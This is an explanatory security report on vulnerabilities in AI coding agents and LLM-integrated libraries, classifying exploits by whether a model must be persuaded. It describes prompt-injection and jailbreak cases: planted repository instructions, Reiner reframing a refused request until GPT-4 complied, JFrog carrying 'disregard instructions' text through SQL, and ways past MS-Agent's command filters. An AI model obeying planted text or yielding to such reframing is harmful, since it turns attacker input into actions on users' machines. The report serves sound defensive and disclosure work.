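# Software vulnerabilities in AI coding and agent tools that work only if the model is persuaded to misbehave

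## How can an attacker's text become an action on a developer's computer?

AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot let a programmer describe a task in ordinary language and have a language model carry it out on the programmer's own machine, where it reads the project, edits files and runs commands. Each of these tools is an agent, meaning a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop so that it can act as well as answer. Like all software, agents have security flaws. An attacker cannot reach some of these flaws directly and can only leave text where the model will read it. Such a flaw does harm only if the model then requests the harmful action, and the model may refuse because its developers trained it to decline some requests. Whether the exploit works therefore depends on both a bug in the code and the model's behaviour, which nobody can determine by reading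 the source code.

### What a CVE is

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. It has an identifier made of a year and a serial number, such as CVE-2025-53773, and a record that names at least one affected product and the type or cause of the flaw.

Separate organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) each assign CVE identifiers within a stated scope. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, give software suppliers, open-source projects, vulnerability researchers and national incident-response teams as examples of CNAs. The CNA with the most fitting scope gets the first opportunity to assign an identifier, and often that is the company that makes the product. If the supplier finds that a vulnerability exists, other CNAs should normally agree, but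 a supplier's finding that there is none is less decisive. If a flaw is public and the supplier declines to assign an identifier or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root must decide whether it is a vulnerability. If the Root decides that it is, it directs another CNA to assign an identifier.

The company that sells a coding agent is therefore often the first to decide whether something the model did exposes a flaw in the product. The CNA rules define a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. A broader clause covers conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy", so some policy must exist, even if it is unwritten. The rules also forbid CNAs from making a decision about assigning a CVE ID based solely on a product's use of artificial intelligence.

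### One turn of a coding agent

The model only produces text. Ordinary software called the harness assembles the model's input, checks the actions it requests and carries them out. Claude Code, the coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a convenient example because its documentation is detailed. Other tools differ in some specifics.

A turn begins when the harness fills the context window, which is all the text the model reads at one time. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists the window's contents as system instructions, the conversation so far, file contents, the output of earlier commands, and CLAUDE.md, a file of the project's standing instructions for the agent. Some of this text comes from Anthropic, some from the developer, and some from whoever wrote the project's files. The harness can label the source of each part, but the labels are also input the model has to interpret,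 and nothing guarantees that the model will give them the right weight.

The model then generates its output, which may include a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its parameters. For example, it might name the shell tool and supply a command line, or name the editing tool and supply a file path and new contents. The request has not yet affected the computer.

Next the harness checks the call. Claude Code first runs hooks, which are scripts that users can add and that can reject a call. It then checks permission rules in the order deny, ask, allow and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. Other vendors use the same three kinds of rule but rank them differently. In the agent tool that Docker documents, allow patterns take precedence over ask patterns, so a call that matches both runs without human approval,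 whereas Claude Code would ask a human to approve it.

If no rule covers the call, the permission mode determines how Claude Code handles it. In Manual mode, Claude Code makes most file edits and runs most shell commands only after the developer confirms them in an approval prompt. A fixed set of read-only commands, such as those that list a directory or search a file, runs without a prompt.

Once a tool call passes the harness's checks, the harness hands it to the operating system, which runs it with the developer's own permissions. Anthropic says the shell tool can run any command the developer could run. The operating system cannot distinguish a command written by a model from one written by a person.

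The result of each action goes back into the model's context window and the loop starts again, sometimes for dozens of actions on a single task. An attacker's text can therefore enter after the task has begun, inside a file the model opens or a web page it fetches while doing legitimate work.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text from an attacker that the model treats as instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it into the tool, and indirect when it arrives in content that someone else asked the model to process, such as a document or the result of a tool call. Attacks on coding agents are mostly indirect, because the person using the agent is usually the victim.

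A jailbreak is input that gets a model to do what its safety training would have it decline.

Security writers disagree about how prompt injection and jailbreaking relate. OWASP, a software-security foundation, treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in its widely used list of risks. The list's entry *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* defines injection very broadly, as prompts that alter a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. Real Python, a site for programmers, restates the entry as treating jailbreaking as the form in which the attacker's input makes the model disregard its safety protocols entirely. A new edition of the list came out in August 2026, and prompt injection still ranks first, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

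Simon Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, objects to treating prompt injection and jailbreaking as the same thing. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definitions. Prompt injection attacks an application by exploiting the way it joins untrusted text to a prompt its developer wrote, much as an SQL injection slips commands into a database query. Willison does not count an attack as prompt injection unless trusted and untrusted text are joined in this way. He defines jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters inside the model.

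Willison's distinction is the more useful one for agents, and this report uses it from here on. Prompt injection defeats the application's instructions, and a jailbreak defeats the model's safety training. The distinction matters because an attack on an agent can fail at either point. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested coding editors against instructions planted in imported files, and counted an attack as unsuccessful if the editor ignored the planted text or refused to run the command. If the model ignored the text, the injection failed. If it refused, it had treated the text as a request but declined it, so the attacker lacked a jailbreak.

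Prompt injection and jailbreaking often occur together in attacks on agents. An attacker who wants something harmless needs only the injection, which gets the model to accept planted text as an instruction. An attacker who wants the model to copy out passwords must also get it to carry out a request that it would probably decline if it recognised the attacker's purpose, so the planted text tends to combine both techniques. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* treats them as distinct and observes that each can enable the other.

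### Trained refusals and written checks

A refusal comes from the model itself, which developers have trained to tend to decline certain requests. Each refusal depends on everything in the context window at that moment, not on a list of forbidden commands, so the model can refuse a command in one session and carry it out in another where the surrounding text is different.

Refusals also vary between models. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, a vendor's blog post, attributes this to each model's separate safety training, which seems at least partly right. A Claude Code user can switch models mid-session with one command, which leaves the permission rules unchanged but may change what the model refuses.

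A harness check is written code, so the same call with the same settings produces the same result every time. Anthropic says permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model". Text in the context window can change what the model attempts, but not what the rules allow.

Written checks can still have gaps. A Claude Code rule for shell commands matches the text of the command, so a rule against one way of invoking a program can miss another, and Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". Once someone finds a gap, a programmer can usually identify the faulty comparison, correct it, and test that the correction holds for every later call of that form. When a model mistakenly complies with an attacker's text, there is no equivalent line of code to correct, but its developers can train it further and measure whether it complies less often.

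Claude Code's auto mode falls between the two. A second model, the classifier, replaces routine approval prompts and blocks actions that go beyond the developer's request or seem to result from hostile content. Anthropic's *Permission modes* says it is the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions from version 2.1.283, and cautions that it "does not guarantee safety". Code enforces the classifier's verdict, and the harness denies an action if the server reviewing it returns no verdict, but the verdict itself comes from a trained model. A block by the classifier therefore depends on training, as a refusal does, but it is not a refusal in the sense used here because the model that asked for the action did not decline it.

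### One line in a repository file

Suppose a developer downloads a public project and asks a coding agent, running in Manual mode, to fix a failing test. Some weeks earlier, a stranger edited the project's contributor guide to ask coding agents to switch the editor to a light colour theme. Switching the theme is harmless, but the developer never asked for it. The stranger's request could fail at several points.

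1. The guide enters the context window when the agent opens it to find out how the project runs its tests. The maintainers could have struck the line out when the stranger proposed it, or the developer could have read the guide first. A deny rule on that file would keep the agent's file-reading tool away from it, though hardly anyone would think to write one for a contributor guide.

2. The model reads the line. It may take it as a fact about the project and carry on with the test, in which case the injection has failed. It cannot safely disregard every instruction it finds in a repository, however, because projects use files like CLAUDE.md precisely to tell agents how to behave.

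3. Having taken the line as an instruction, the model could still refuse. For a colour theme this is unlikely, since there is nothing for safety training to object to. If the line had asked for the developer's passwords, a refusal here would be the model's main contribution to security, and the attacker would have needed a jailbreak to get past it.

4. The model emits a tool call to edit the settings file, and the harness checks it. A hook or a deny rule covering that file blocks the call, whatever led the model to make it. Without one, the developer sees an approval prompt for an edit to a settings file in the middle of a test repair, and can answer no. The developer can also press yes without reading. In the mode that accepts edits automatically, an ordinary file inside the project would change with no prompt at all.

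5. The operating system writes the file. It has no reason to object, because the developer is entitled to change that setting. Had the model requested a shell command instead of an edit, a sandbox (a limit that the operating system places on what a running command can reach) could have stopped the write even after the developer approved it.

6. The edit is now on disk, and only recovery remains. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before changing it, so the developer can rewind. Anthropic notes that these snapshots cover only changes to files. Nothing equivalent calls back data that a command has already sent to another computer.

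The developer's settings determine how many of these points exist in practice. Liu and colleagues assumed in their tests that developers let the editor run terminal commands without confirmation, which they describe as common practice. If such a developer also has no deny rules and no sandbox, nothing at the fourth or fifth point blocks a command, and what happens to the computer depends on how the model responds to the attacker's text.

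## Which exploits need the model's cooperation, and which do not?

Many flaws in coding agents are in the code that checks tool calls, and in normal operation only the model writes tool calls. Suppose a harness parses a certain form of shell command incorrectly and runs it without an approval prompt. An attacker who knows about this flaw cannot send the command to the harness directly, so they can exploit the flaw only if the model writes the command.

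Other flaws lie in code that runs at startup, installs plugins or accepts requests over a network, and an attacker can reach many of these without the model. Reports describe both kinds as attacks on AI agents and don't always make clear whether the attacker had to persuade a model to misbehave.

### A test with two imagined models

Suppose an exploit is tried twice against the same harness, with the same settings, developer and task. In the first trial, an obedient model follows every instruction it reads, whoever wrote it. In the second, a strict model follows the developer and the vendor. It still reads outside content and uses the information in it, but ignores any instructions it contains. Outside content is anything that neither the developer nor the vendor wrote, including a file of standing instructions that came with a stranger's repository.

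An exploit that works with both models is model-independent. The attacker does not need the model's cooperation, so training the model to refuse more often would not help.

If an exploit works only with the obedient model, the attacker needs the model's cooperation. These exploits fall into two types, depending on how the model shipped with the product would respond to a plain request that openly states what the action will do. If the shipped model would comply, the exploit is injection-only, because prompt injection is enough. If it would decline, the exploit is refusal-dependent, and the attacker also needs a jailbreak.

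The test applies to each exploit separately, because one CVE can cover several. For example, an attacker could use the imagined flaw in reading shell commands to change a colour theme or to copy out passwords. The first exploit is probably injection-only and the second is probably refusal-dependent, though both use the same bug.

An exploit's category can change with the model or the wording of the request, because refusals vary. *Claude Code*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red about a data-theft flaw (CVE-2025-55284), reports that the model refused some forms of the request and carried out others. The distinction between injection-only and refusal-dependent exploits is therefore blurry. Model-independent exploits are much easier to distinguish, because that category depends mostly on how the harness works.

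### CoreBreak: tool calls that no model made

In August 2026, security researchers Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented CoreBreak, a group of flaws in agent software, at the Black Hat USA security conference. Each flaw allowed the software to run a tool call that no model had authorised.

The simplest example that does not need the model's cooperation is CVE-2026-18830, in the harness that Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs for customers as part of its Bedrock AgentCore service. A customer's program sends the harness a list of messages, the harness passes them to a model, and the model's reply may contain a tool call. The harness did not check that tool calls came from the model. According to AWS's bulletin *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), if the newest message in a request already contained a tool call, the harness could run the tool directly, "without model mediation". The caller had to be an authenticated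 user and could reach only the tools configured on that harness. By 31 July 2026, AWS had changed its servers to reject requests whose final message contains a tool call supplied by the caller, so customers had nothing to install.

In CVE-2026-18236 the attacker forged an approval. The flaw was in Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a framework for building agents. When a tool needs human approval, ADK sends out a confirmation request and waits for the reply. OSV's *CVE-2026-18236*, an entry in an open database of vulnerabilities, lists three checks that ADK failed to make on the reply:

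- whether the tool was registered to the agent that was about to run it
- whether the tool required confirmation at all
- whether the arguments matched the original tool call in the session history

Someone able to insert events into that history could therefore approve a call that no model had made, or approve a real call with different arguments. Changing the arguments requires the model to have made a call, but an ordinary call made for the developer's purposes is enough, and the strict model makes those too, so the exploit is model-independent in both cases.

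trackr.live's *CoreBreak*, a security blog's analysis, dates Google's fix to version 2.5.0 of ADK for Python, released on 16 July 2026. It also covers two related CVEs in packages from the software company Vercel. There, a relay between a sandbox and the tools outside it decided whether to trust a program by looking at the program's command line, which other code in the sandbox could imitate.

trackr.live complains that press coverage ran together the conditions for these attacks, and the complaint seems fair. AWS's flaw required an authenticated caller. Google's required a way into the session history, which may or may not require logging in, depending on how the developer built the application. Vercel's required a Linux machine, a live session with at least one outside tool available, and untrusted code already running inside the sandbox. So a model-independent exploit is not necessarily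 an easy one. None of these attacks required a persuaded model, however, and a company that had carefully tested how often its agent refuses destructive requests would have learned nothing about its exposure to them.

Whether this behaviour counts as a flaw depends partly on where it occurs. Strands, the open-source toolkit underneath the AWS harness, still runs a tool call it finds in the last message without consulting a model, at least in the Python version that trackr.live examined in early August. Its documentation tells developers that an agent treats its message history as trusted input. Running the call this way is a reasonable way to resume an interrupted task as long as only the framework writes the history. It becomes dangerous when a developer's application passes a caller's structured data straight into the history, and the developer then has to add the missing check. The two-model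 test puts Strands and the managed service in the same category, since no model takes part in either. But AWS assigned a CVE to the managed service, and Strands has none.

### Flaws that acted before the trust dialog

When a developer first opens a folder in Claude Code, a trust dialog asks whether they trust the folder's contents. CVE-2025-65099 let a project's code run before the developer answered. According to *CVE-2025-65099*, an entry in the security company Wiz's database, Claude Code checked at startup which version of Yarn was on the machine. Yarn manages packages of JavaScript code, and its configuration files can name other code for it to load. If the folder contained an attacker's configuration files, the version check ran the attacker's code.

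According to the official CVE record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025), the exploit required the developer to start Claude Code in an untrusted directory while using Yarn 3.0 or above. The harness checked the Yarn version itself during startup, so the model had no opportunity to help or refuse. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.39. The record is easy to confuse with GitLab's *CVE-2025-59828* (2025), an entry from two months earlier whose description has almost identical wording.

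CVE-2026-33068 is harder to classify. Before version 2.1.53, Claude Code read its permission mode from settings files, including one inside the repository, before it decided whether to show the trust dialog. A malicious repository could therefore select the mode that bypasses permission prompts, and the developer would never see the trust dialog. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's advisory, this made it "easier for an attacker-controlled repository to gain tool execution" without the developer's explicit consent.

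"Easier" is accurate because suppressing the dialog removes a safeguard but doesn't yet run anything for the attacker. The repository can suppress the dialog with either imagined model, because the harness reads the settings file by itself. If the next step is a planted instruction, the obedient model follows it and the strict model doesn't, so that attack needs the model's cooperation even though the bypass doesn't. A chain of steps needs cooperation if any one of its steps does, so it helps to test each step separately before describing the whole chain.

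A later flaw in the same dialog could be exploited without the model's cooperation at any step. OSV's *CVE-2026-40068* describes how Claude Code versions 2.1.63 through 2.1.83 could mistake a malicious repository for one that the developer already trusted. Claude Code then skipped the dialog and immediately ran the hooks defined in the repository. The harness runs hooks itself, so the attacker did not need the model to make a tool call. The attacker did have to know or guess the location of a folder that the developer had trusted before. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.84.

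### Plugin4Shell

Plugin4Shell, which the security company Air Security published on 17 September 2026, affected Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. All four coding agents can install plugins, which are add-ons listed in a catalogue called a marketplace. A marketplace can pin a plugin to one snapshot of its code, identified by a 40-character string, to stop the plugin from changing after review.

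*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the agents requested the pinned snapshot but never checked what they received. Git, the version-control program that fetches the code, lets a branch (a named line of development) have a name that looks like a snapshot's identifier. Whoever controlled the plugin's repository could use this to deliver different code, and the agent would still report a clean install at the pinned version. Gemini CLI had a different form of the same fault. The fix is a single check after the code is fetched. If the snapshot on disk isn't the one the marketplace named, the agent stops.

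The harness fetches plugins itself, so it makes no difference here whether the model is obedient or strict. In Claude Code and Codex, the harness also updates plugins in the background by default. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* quotes the researchers as saying that a swap can therefore reach an already installed plugin when the marketplace moves the pin to a new version. The researchers call the flaw zero-click because the developer does nothing to trigger it.

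The attacker still has to control the repository of a plugin that people use, either by publishing a useful one and waiting or by taking over someone else's. The repository must also be on a host that permits such branch names. GitHub forbids them and cited that rule when it responded about Copilot. The researchers replied that Copilot also supports repositories hosted elsewhere, according to *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* on the Italian technology site IlSoftware.it.

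The contents of the substituted plugin also matter. If it contains program code that the harness runs, the attack doesn't need the model's cooperation. But some add-ons consist largely of written instructions for the model, and replacing those only puts the attacker's text in the context window. The substitution would succeed with either imagined model, but the harm would depend on whether the model followed the new instructions.

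Air Security sells a plugin marketplace and a filter that it says the flaw did not affect, so it has a commercial interest in the story. Its account has some independent support. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) found an entry about verifying plugin downloads in the public change log for Codex 0.146.0, the version Air Security lists as fixed. The evidence for Claude Code is thinner, because Air Security says Anthropic confirmed a fix in version 2.1.179, but the release notes for that version don't mention one. On 27 September, Digital Matters found no sign of a fix for Copilot, and Google is retiring Gemini CLI for most users instead of repairing it. Digital Matters also found no CVE identifier for the flaw, so anyone who searched only the CVE catalogue would have missed it.

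### A recurring sentence in Claude Code advisories

A sentence that recurs in Anthropic's advisories for Claude Code comes close to describing the model's part in an exploit. For example, CVE-2025-58764 was a command-parsing error that let an untrusted command run without the developer's confirmation. Anthropic writes in its advisory, reproduced in OSV's *Claude Code rg vulnerability does not protect against approval prompt bypass* (2025), that reliably exploiting the flaw "requires the ability to add untrusted content into a Claude Code context window".

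This is a condition about access: the attacker must be able to place text in something that Claude Code will read.

The sentence leaves out what the model must do once the text is in its context window, which is to treat the text as an instruction, not refuse it, and write the command in a form that the harness misreads. Depending on the model and the wording, the ability to edit a project's documentation may be roughly all an attacker needs to run commands on the computers of everyone who opens the project with a vulnerable version, or it may be far from enough. Anthropic does not name the model or say how often it complied. The severity rating does not provide this information either. It marks the attack's complexity as low and lists no special requirements.

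A reader cannot tell from the sentence alone whether an exploit is injection-only or refusal-dependent, but there are decent reasons to leave out how often the model complies. A compliance rate would apply only to particular models and wordings, and would soon be out of date. Saying that the model usually refuses might also encourage people to put off the update. And Anthropic could fix the parsing error, as it did in version 1.0.105, without knowing how often anyone could exploit it.

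It does give a fair hint that an exploit passes through the model. Anthropic's advisories for the Yarn flaw and CVE-2026-33068 do not contain it. Their conditions concern the state of the machine and the contents of the repository, as one would expect of flaws in code that runs before the model does anything. Two advisories are too few to generalise from, however, and an attack may still need the model later, as CVE-2026-33068 shows.

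The word "reliably" suggests that the flaw could sometimes take effect without any untrusted content in the context window. This would most likely happen if the model, while working on a legitimate task, wrote a command that the harness parses incorrectly.

### Borderline cases

If a model accidentally triggers a parsing error like this while doing the developer's task, a command runs without the approval prompt the developer expected. When no attacker is involved, this is usually harmless because the command was part of the task. However, an attacker can set up a project so that a model causes damage by doing the task in the ordinary way, without misbehaving.

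Suppose a developer downloads a stranger's project and asks the agent to run the project's tests. The strict model runs them because the developer asked it to, and any malicious code the stranger put in them runs too. If the repository has also used CVE-2026-33068 to put Claude Code into its permissive mode, the developer doesn't get an approval prompt first.

This exploit is model-independent by the two-model test, even though the model wrote the command that started the tests. "Cooperation" in the two-model test means following the attacker's instructions, and here the model followed only the developer's. Training it to ignore planted instructions would not protect this developer. Training it to inspect unfamiliar code before running it might help, so the model matters here in a way it did not for the Yarn flaw.

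Some exploits would succeed occasionally with the strict model and nearly always with the obedient one. For these, comparing success rates is better than giving a yes-or-no answer. For example, if a hypothetical exploit worked in 90 of 100 sessions with the obedient model and 5 of 100 with the strict one, about 85 of the 90 percentage points would depend on the model's cooperation.

False information is harder to classify with this test because the strict model ignores outside instructions but still treats what it reads as true. According to trackr.live, the Strands documentation warns about both forged tool calls and forged tool results. A forged tool call in the last message runs directly, while a forged result can only influence the model's next step by misrepresenting what a tool did. For example, if a forged result reports that a backup has finished, a model that the developer has asked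 to free up disk space may delete the only good copy of the data.

The obedient and the strict model would both make that mistake, so the exploit counts as model-independent under the test. But a more sceptical model might have checked that the backup existed, and the attack would then have failed. The case also doesn't fit the definition of prompt injection, because the forged result contains no instruction. The attacker has given the model false information about the state of the world, and the deletion is a sensible response to that information.

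## How did the problem first appear in libraries that run code written by a model?

The earliest CVEs of this kind are older than most coding agents. They come from libraries for building chatbots and data tools. Models handled some questions badly, such as long calculations, but could often write a short program that produced the right answer. The libraries therefore put the user's question into a prompt template (a fixed set of instructions with a gap for the question), executed the code the model wrote in reply, and returned the result.

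If one person runs such a library on their own laptop, there is little to attack, because they can already run any code they like. But if a company puts the library behind a public website, anyone who can type a question can influence the code that runs on the company's server. The user is then attacking the company, so the prompt injection is direct, unlike in most attacks on coding agents. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a guide to risks for industry and public authorities, gives the example of a maths website where an attacker might get the model to write code that encrypts a connected database or extracts its contents.

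### LangChain's maths chain

LangChain is an open-source library for building applications around language models. Its maths chain took a question such as what the first six Fibonacci numbers add up to, had a model translate it into Python, and passed the reply to exec, a Python function that runs whatever code it receives.

According to NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection*, the chain was designed on the assumption that its template would keep the model to mathematics. Nothing else restricted the model, because the chain ran its code in a full Python interpreter. NVIDIA's security testers typed an instruction instead of a maths problem, and the model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, followed it. They had to get the model to abandon its assigned task, but they didn't have to overcome a safety objection. Their demonstration only displayed the contents of a file, and at least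 in that form the exploit was injection-only.

Someone reported the flaw publicly on 30 January 2023, and two more reports followed in February. NVIDIA requested a CVE at the end of March because the flaw was severe and LangChain had not dealt with it promptly. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) appeared on 5 April and lists LangChain versions up to 0.0.131 as affected. NVIDIA says version 0.0.141 fixed the exploit it had found.

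LangChain's developers needed more than one attempt to fix it. Consumer Reports' *Who's Verifying the Verifier* includes an account by Include Security, a firm that was reviewing a prototype built with LangChain. An early patch used eval, a related Python function. It stopped some of the reported attacks but still let an attacker run system commands, which Include Security called "almost as bad as the initial problem". The developers later replaced the interpreter with numexpr, a library for evaluating mathematical expressions. The model was as easy to persuade as before, but it could do much less once persuaded. However, numexpr could also be exploited. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023) describes how an attacker could run arbitrary code through its evaluation function in LangChain 0.0.245. LangChain patched this in version 0.0.308.

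A calculator could replace Python in LangChain's maths chain, but other parts of LangChain needed a real interpreter, including an agent that analysed tables of data by writing and running Python. Include Security found that the agent's clean-up function removed only spaces, the word "python" and some formatting marks from the model's code. Developers had discussed running the code in a restricted environment, but a housekeeping bot closed three of these discussions with nothing resolved. The developers eventually moved the agent to a directory for experimental code. The US National Vulnerability Database advised users to upgrade, although anyone who imported the agent from its new location could still be attacked. Consumer Reports began looking for ways to avoid using a Python interpreter.

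### Vanna's charts

Vanna.AI is a Python library that lets people query a database in ordinary language. In *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024), the security company JFrog described a problem it had found in the library's chart-drawing feature. This problem is worse than the more obvious risk that an attacker might make the library run a harmful query.

Vanna first told the model it was a database expert and asked for a valid query in SQL, the standard database language, with no explanation. After running the query, Vanna sent the model the user's question, the query and a description of the results, and asked for only the Python code for a chart. It then ran the reply with Python's exec function. Charts were on by default, so a developer who only wanted staff to look up sales figures also installed a way to run Python.

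JFrog's researchers first told the model to disregard its instructions. The model complied, but its answer was not valid SQL, so the database rejected it and the attack failed. The researchers got around this by carrying their text through a valid query and into the second prompt. JFrog reports no refusal by the model at any stage.

JFrog's *JFSA-2024-001034449* (2024), the advisory for CVE-2024-5565, classes the flaw as prompt injection and tells developers to turn charts off when questions come from outside. Tong Liu, a security researcher, had independently found the same flaw, which received a second identifier, CVE-2024-5826. That entry, as reproduced in Vulners' *CVE-2024-5826 Remote Code Execution via Prompt Injection in vanna-ai/vanna*, gives the root cause as the lack of a sandbox around the model's code. Both diagnoses are reasonable, but the first suggests making the model harder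 to persuade, while the second suggests limiting what its code can reach. Vanna's maintainer responded to JFrog with a hardening guide, which left each developer to apply the protection.

### A systematic search

Tong Liu had already been looking for this pattern across the field. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, presented a tool called LLMSmith that searches for remote code execution (RCE), an attacker's ability to run code of their choice on someone else's machine. (This is a different group from the Liu and colleagues who tested coding editors.)

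LLMSmith reads a library's source code without running it. It traces chains of function calls that start at a function an application developer would use and end at one that executes code. The researchers counted a starting function as vulnerable if it met three conditions:

- it accepts the user's input
- it involves a language model
- it ends by executing code from the model's reply or from the user's input

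The last condition also covers code that comes straight from the user's input. An attacker can supply that code without getting a model to write it, so a flaw found by LLMSmith doesn't necessarily depend on the model's output.

The tool extracted 51 call chains from 11 libraries in about 20 seconds, with a false-positive rate of 13.7%. The researchers tested the candidates on their own machines and found 20 vulnerabilities. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, and one allowed an attacker to read and write files. The libraries' developers confirmed 17 of the 20. Thirteen received CVE identifiers, and six of those scored 9.8 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale.

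To find out whether the flaws mattered in live applications, the researchers also searched public repositories for projects that used the vulnerable functions and noted where those projects were running online. They then used keywords from the project descriptions to search app markets for similar closed-source products. The two searches produced 51 applications. Their attacks succeeded on 17, with remote code execution on 16 and SQL injection on the other.

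Liu and colleagues list several things that can stop such an attack: the randomness of the model's replies, defences against malicious prompts, isolation of the process that runs the code, and limits on network access. A refusal prevents the model from writing harmful code, and isolation restricts what the code can touch if the model complies, so an attacker has to get past both. LLMSmith therefore tested each application in steps, and when a response suggested that a protection was in the way, it tried techniques for escaping it.

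Any of these obstacles could have caused the 34 failures, so that number doesn't measure how often models refused. The one-in-three success rate doesn't apply to AI applications in general either, because the researchers picked these 51 for looking vulnerable.

### A calculator with a sandbox and a reluctant model

LoLLMs, an interface to many different models, had both obstacles in one small feature, a calculator much like LangChain's. *Anatomy of an LLM RCE* (Reiner, 2024) describes how it worked. The model wrote an expression, and Python evaluated it in a sandbox that removed the built-in functions and allowed only names from the math module.

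Reiner, a researcher at the security company CyberArk, already knew how to escape that kind of sandbox. But the model, one of OpenAI's GPT-4 series, did not pass his expression to the calculator, probably because of safety training, he says. He stated his aim just as openly in a second request, which also failed. In the third, he presented the same text as a harmless task, and the model complied. The flaw is listed as CVE-2024-6982, and LoLLMs has since fixed it.

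Unlike the maths chain exploit, this one worked only if the model could be persuaded not to refuse. The two tools had nearly the same design, so the difference probably came from the newer model, though Reiner's request may also have looked more suspicious than NVIDIA's. Reiner needed only three tries to get past the refusals. But this is one researcher's account of an attack that eventually worked, and we don't know how many others gave up. LoLLMs users also choose their own models, so how hard the flaw was to exploit depended on which model each user chose.

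### MS-Agent's list of forbidden commands

By 2026 developers were giving models direct access to the shell, the program that runs operating-system commands. MS-Agent, an open-source agent framework from ModelScope, has a Shell tool for this purpose. SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in MS-Agent AI Framework Can Allow Full System Compromise* reports that security researcher Itamar Yochpaz discovered CVE-2026-2256 in version 1.5.2.

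In this indirect injection, the attacker's text, in a document or log for example, has to get the model to choose the Shell tool and write the harmful command. SecurityWeek does not name the model Yochpaz used or report how often it complied, so it is unclear from the article whether the exploit needs a jailbreak as well as an injection.

Unlike the maths chain, MS-Agent checked the model's output before running it. The check had six layers and compared each command with patterns of dangerous commands. Yochpaz found three general ways past it. An attacker could run code through interpreters the check allowed, send data out through network programs it allowed, or exploit differences between how the check and the shell parsed a command. Anthropic warns of similar gaps in Claude Code's rules for shell commands.

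LangChain's early patch had much the same weakness, and numexpr worked better because it allowed only a short list of operations. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, recommended a similar change for MS-Agent, along with stronger isolation and fewer privileges. CERT/CC had received no response from the supplier when it published its advisory.

### The same application with seven models

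A model's output can do damage without being executed as code. NVIDIA's 2023 post covered two other LangChain chains, one that let an attacker choose which address the server fetched (CVE-2023-32786) and one that let them run their own database queries (CVE-2023-32785). Web developers have long known these flaws as server-side request forgery and SQL injection.

In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (August 2026), Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe eight classic web vulnerabilities that an attacker can reach through a model. They leave out attacks that make an application execute model-written code, which they regard as LLMSmith's subject. They argue that the model usually doesn't create the flaw and only passes the attacker's influence to a component that trusts the model's output.

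TicketOracle, a concert website built to test server-side request forgery, has a chatbot that can fetch any web address. The server also has an administrative interface that accepts connections only from the server itself, so the chatbot can reach it but outsiders can't. Four attacks used the chat window, and a fifth hid instructions in a concert review, which the model read when an innocent user asked about the event. The table gives the number of successes in ten attempts.

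| Model | Probe a port | Read user records | Delete, with confirmation | Delete, with no reply | Planted review | Planted review, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
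| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row used the same code, apart from the stricter prompt in the last column. Someone who tested TicketOracle only with Claude Opus 4.6 might have concluded that it was safe, even though a test with Llama 3.3 would have shown that it was highly vulnerable.

The zeros are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers made all ten attempts in one conversation, so the model's earlier refusals were in its context for each later attempt. Claude's refusals became shorter and firmer, which suggests that the attempts influenced one another. The researchers also did not try to develop new jailbreaks. A determined attacker would start fresh conversations and vary the wording.

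The stricter prompt contained a list of permitted addresses and an instruction to refuse all others. It blocked all four chat attacks on every model. Against the planted review, it seemed to help GPT-oss and harm Llama, but the attack had changed too. For the stricter version, the researchers added to the review a false announcement that the list had changed, so Llama's rise from 6 to 10 may reflect a better attack. The list was only text in the prompt. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian consider checks in the application's own code the most important protection, because those checks don't depend on the model's compliance.

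### The supplier's defence

The developers of a library that only supplies components can argue that the flaw is the responsibility of whoever connected a model to something dangerous. LangChain made this argument about MITRE's *CVE-2025-46059* (2025). The entry concerns the toolkit that connects LangChain agents to Gmail, and describes how a crafted email could lead to arbitrary code execution. LangChain disputes the entry, saying the code execution came from "user-written code that does not adhere to the LangChain security practices".

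The dispute came after the entry was public. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-46059* (2025), which tracks changes to the entry, shows that the first description, from 29 July 2025, mentioned no objection. The US cybersecurity agency CISA scored the flaw 9.8 the same day. The entry is now tagged "disputed" but still has that score.

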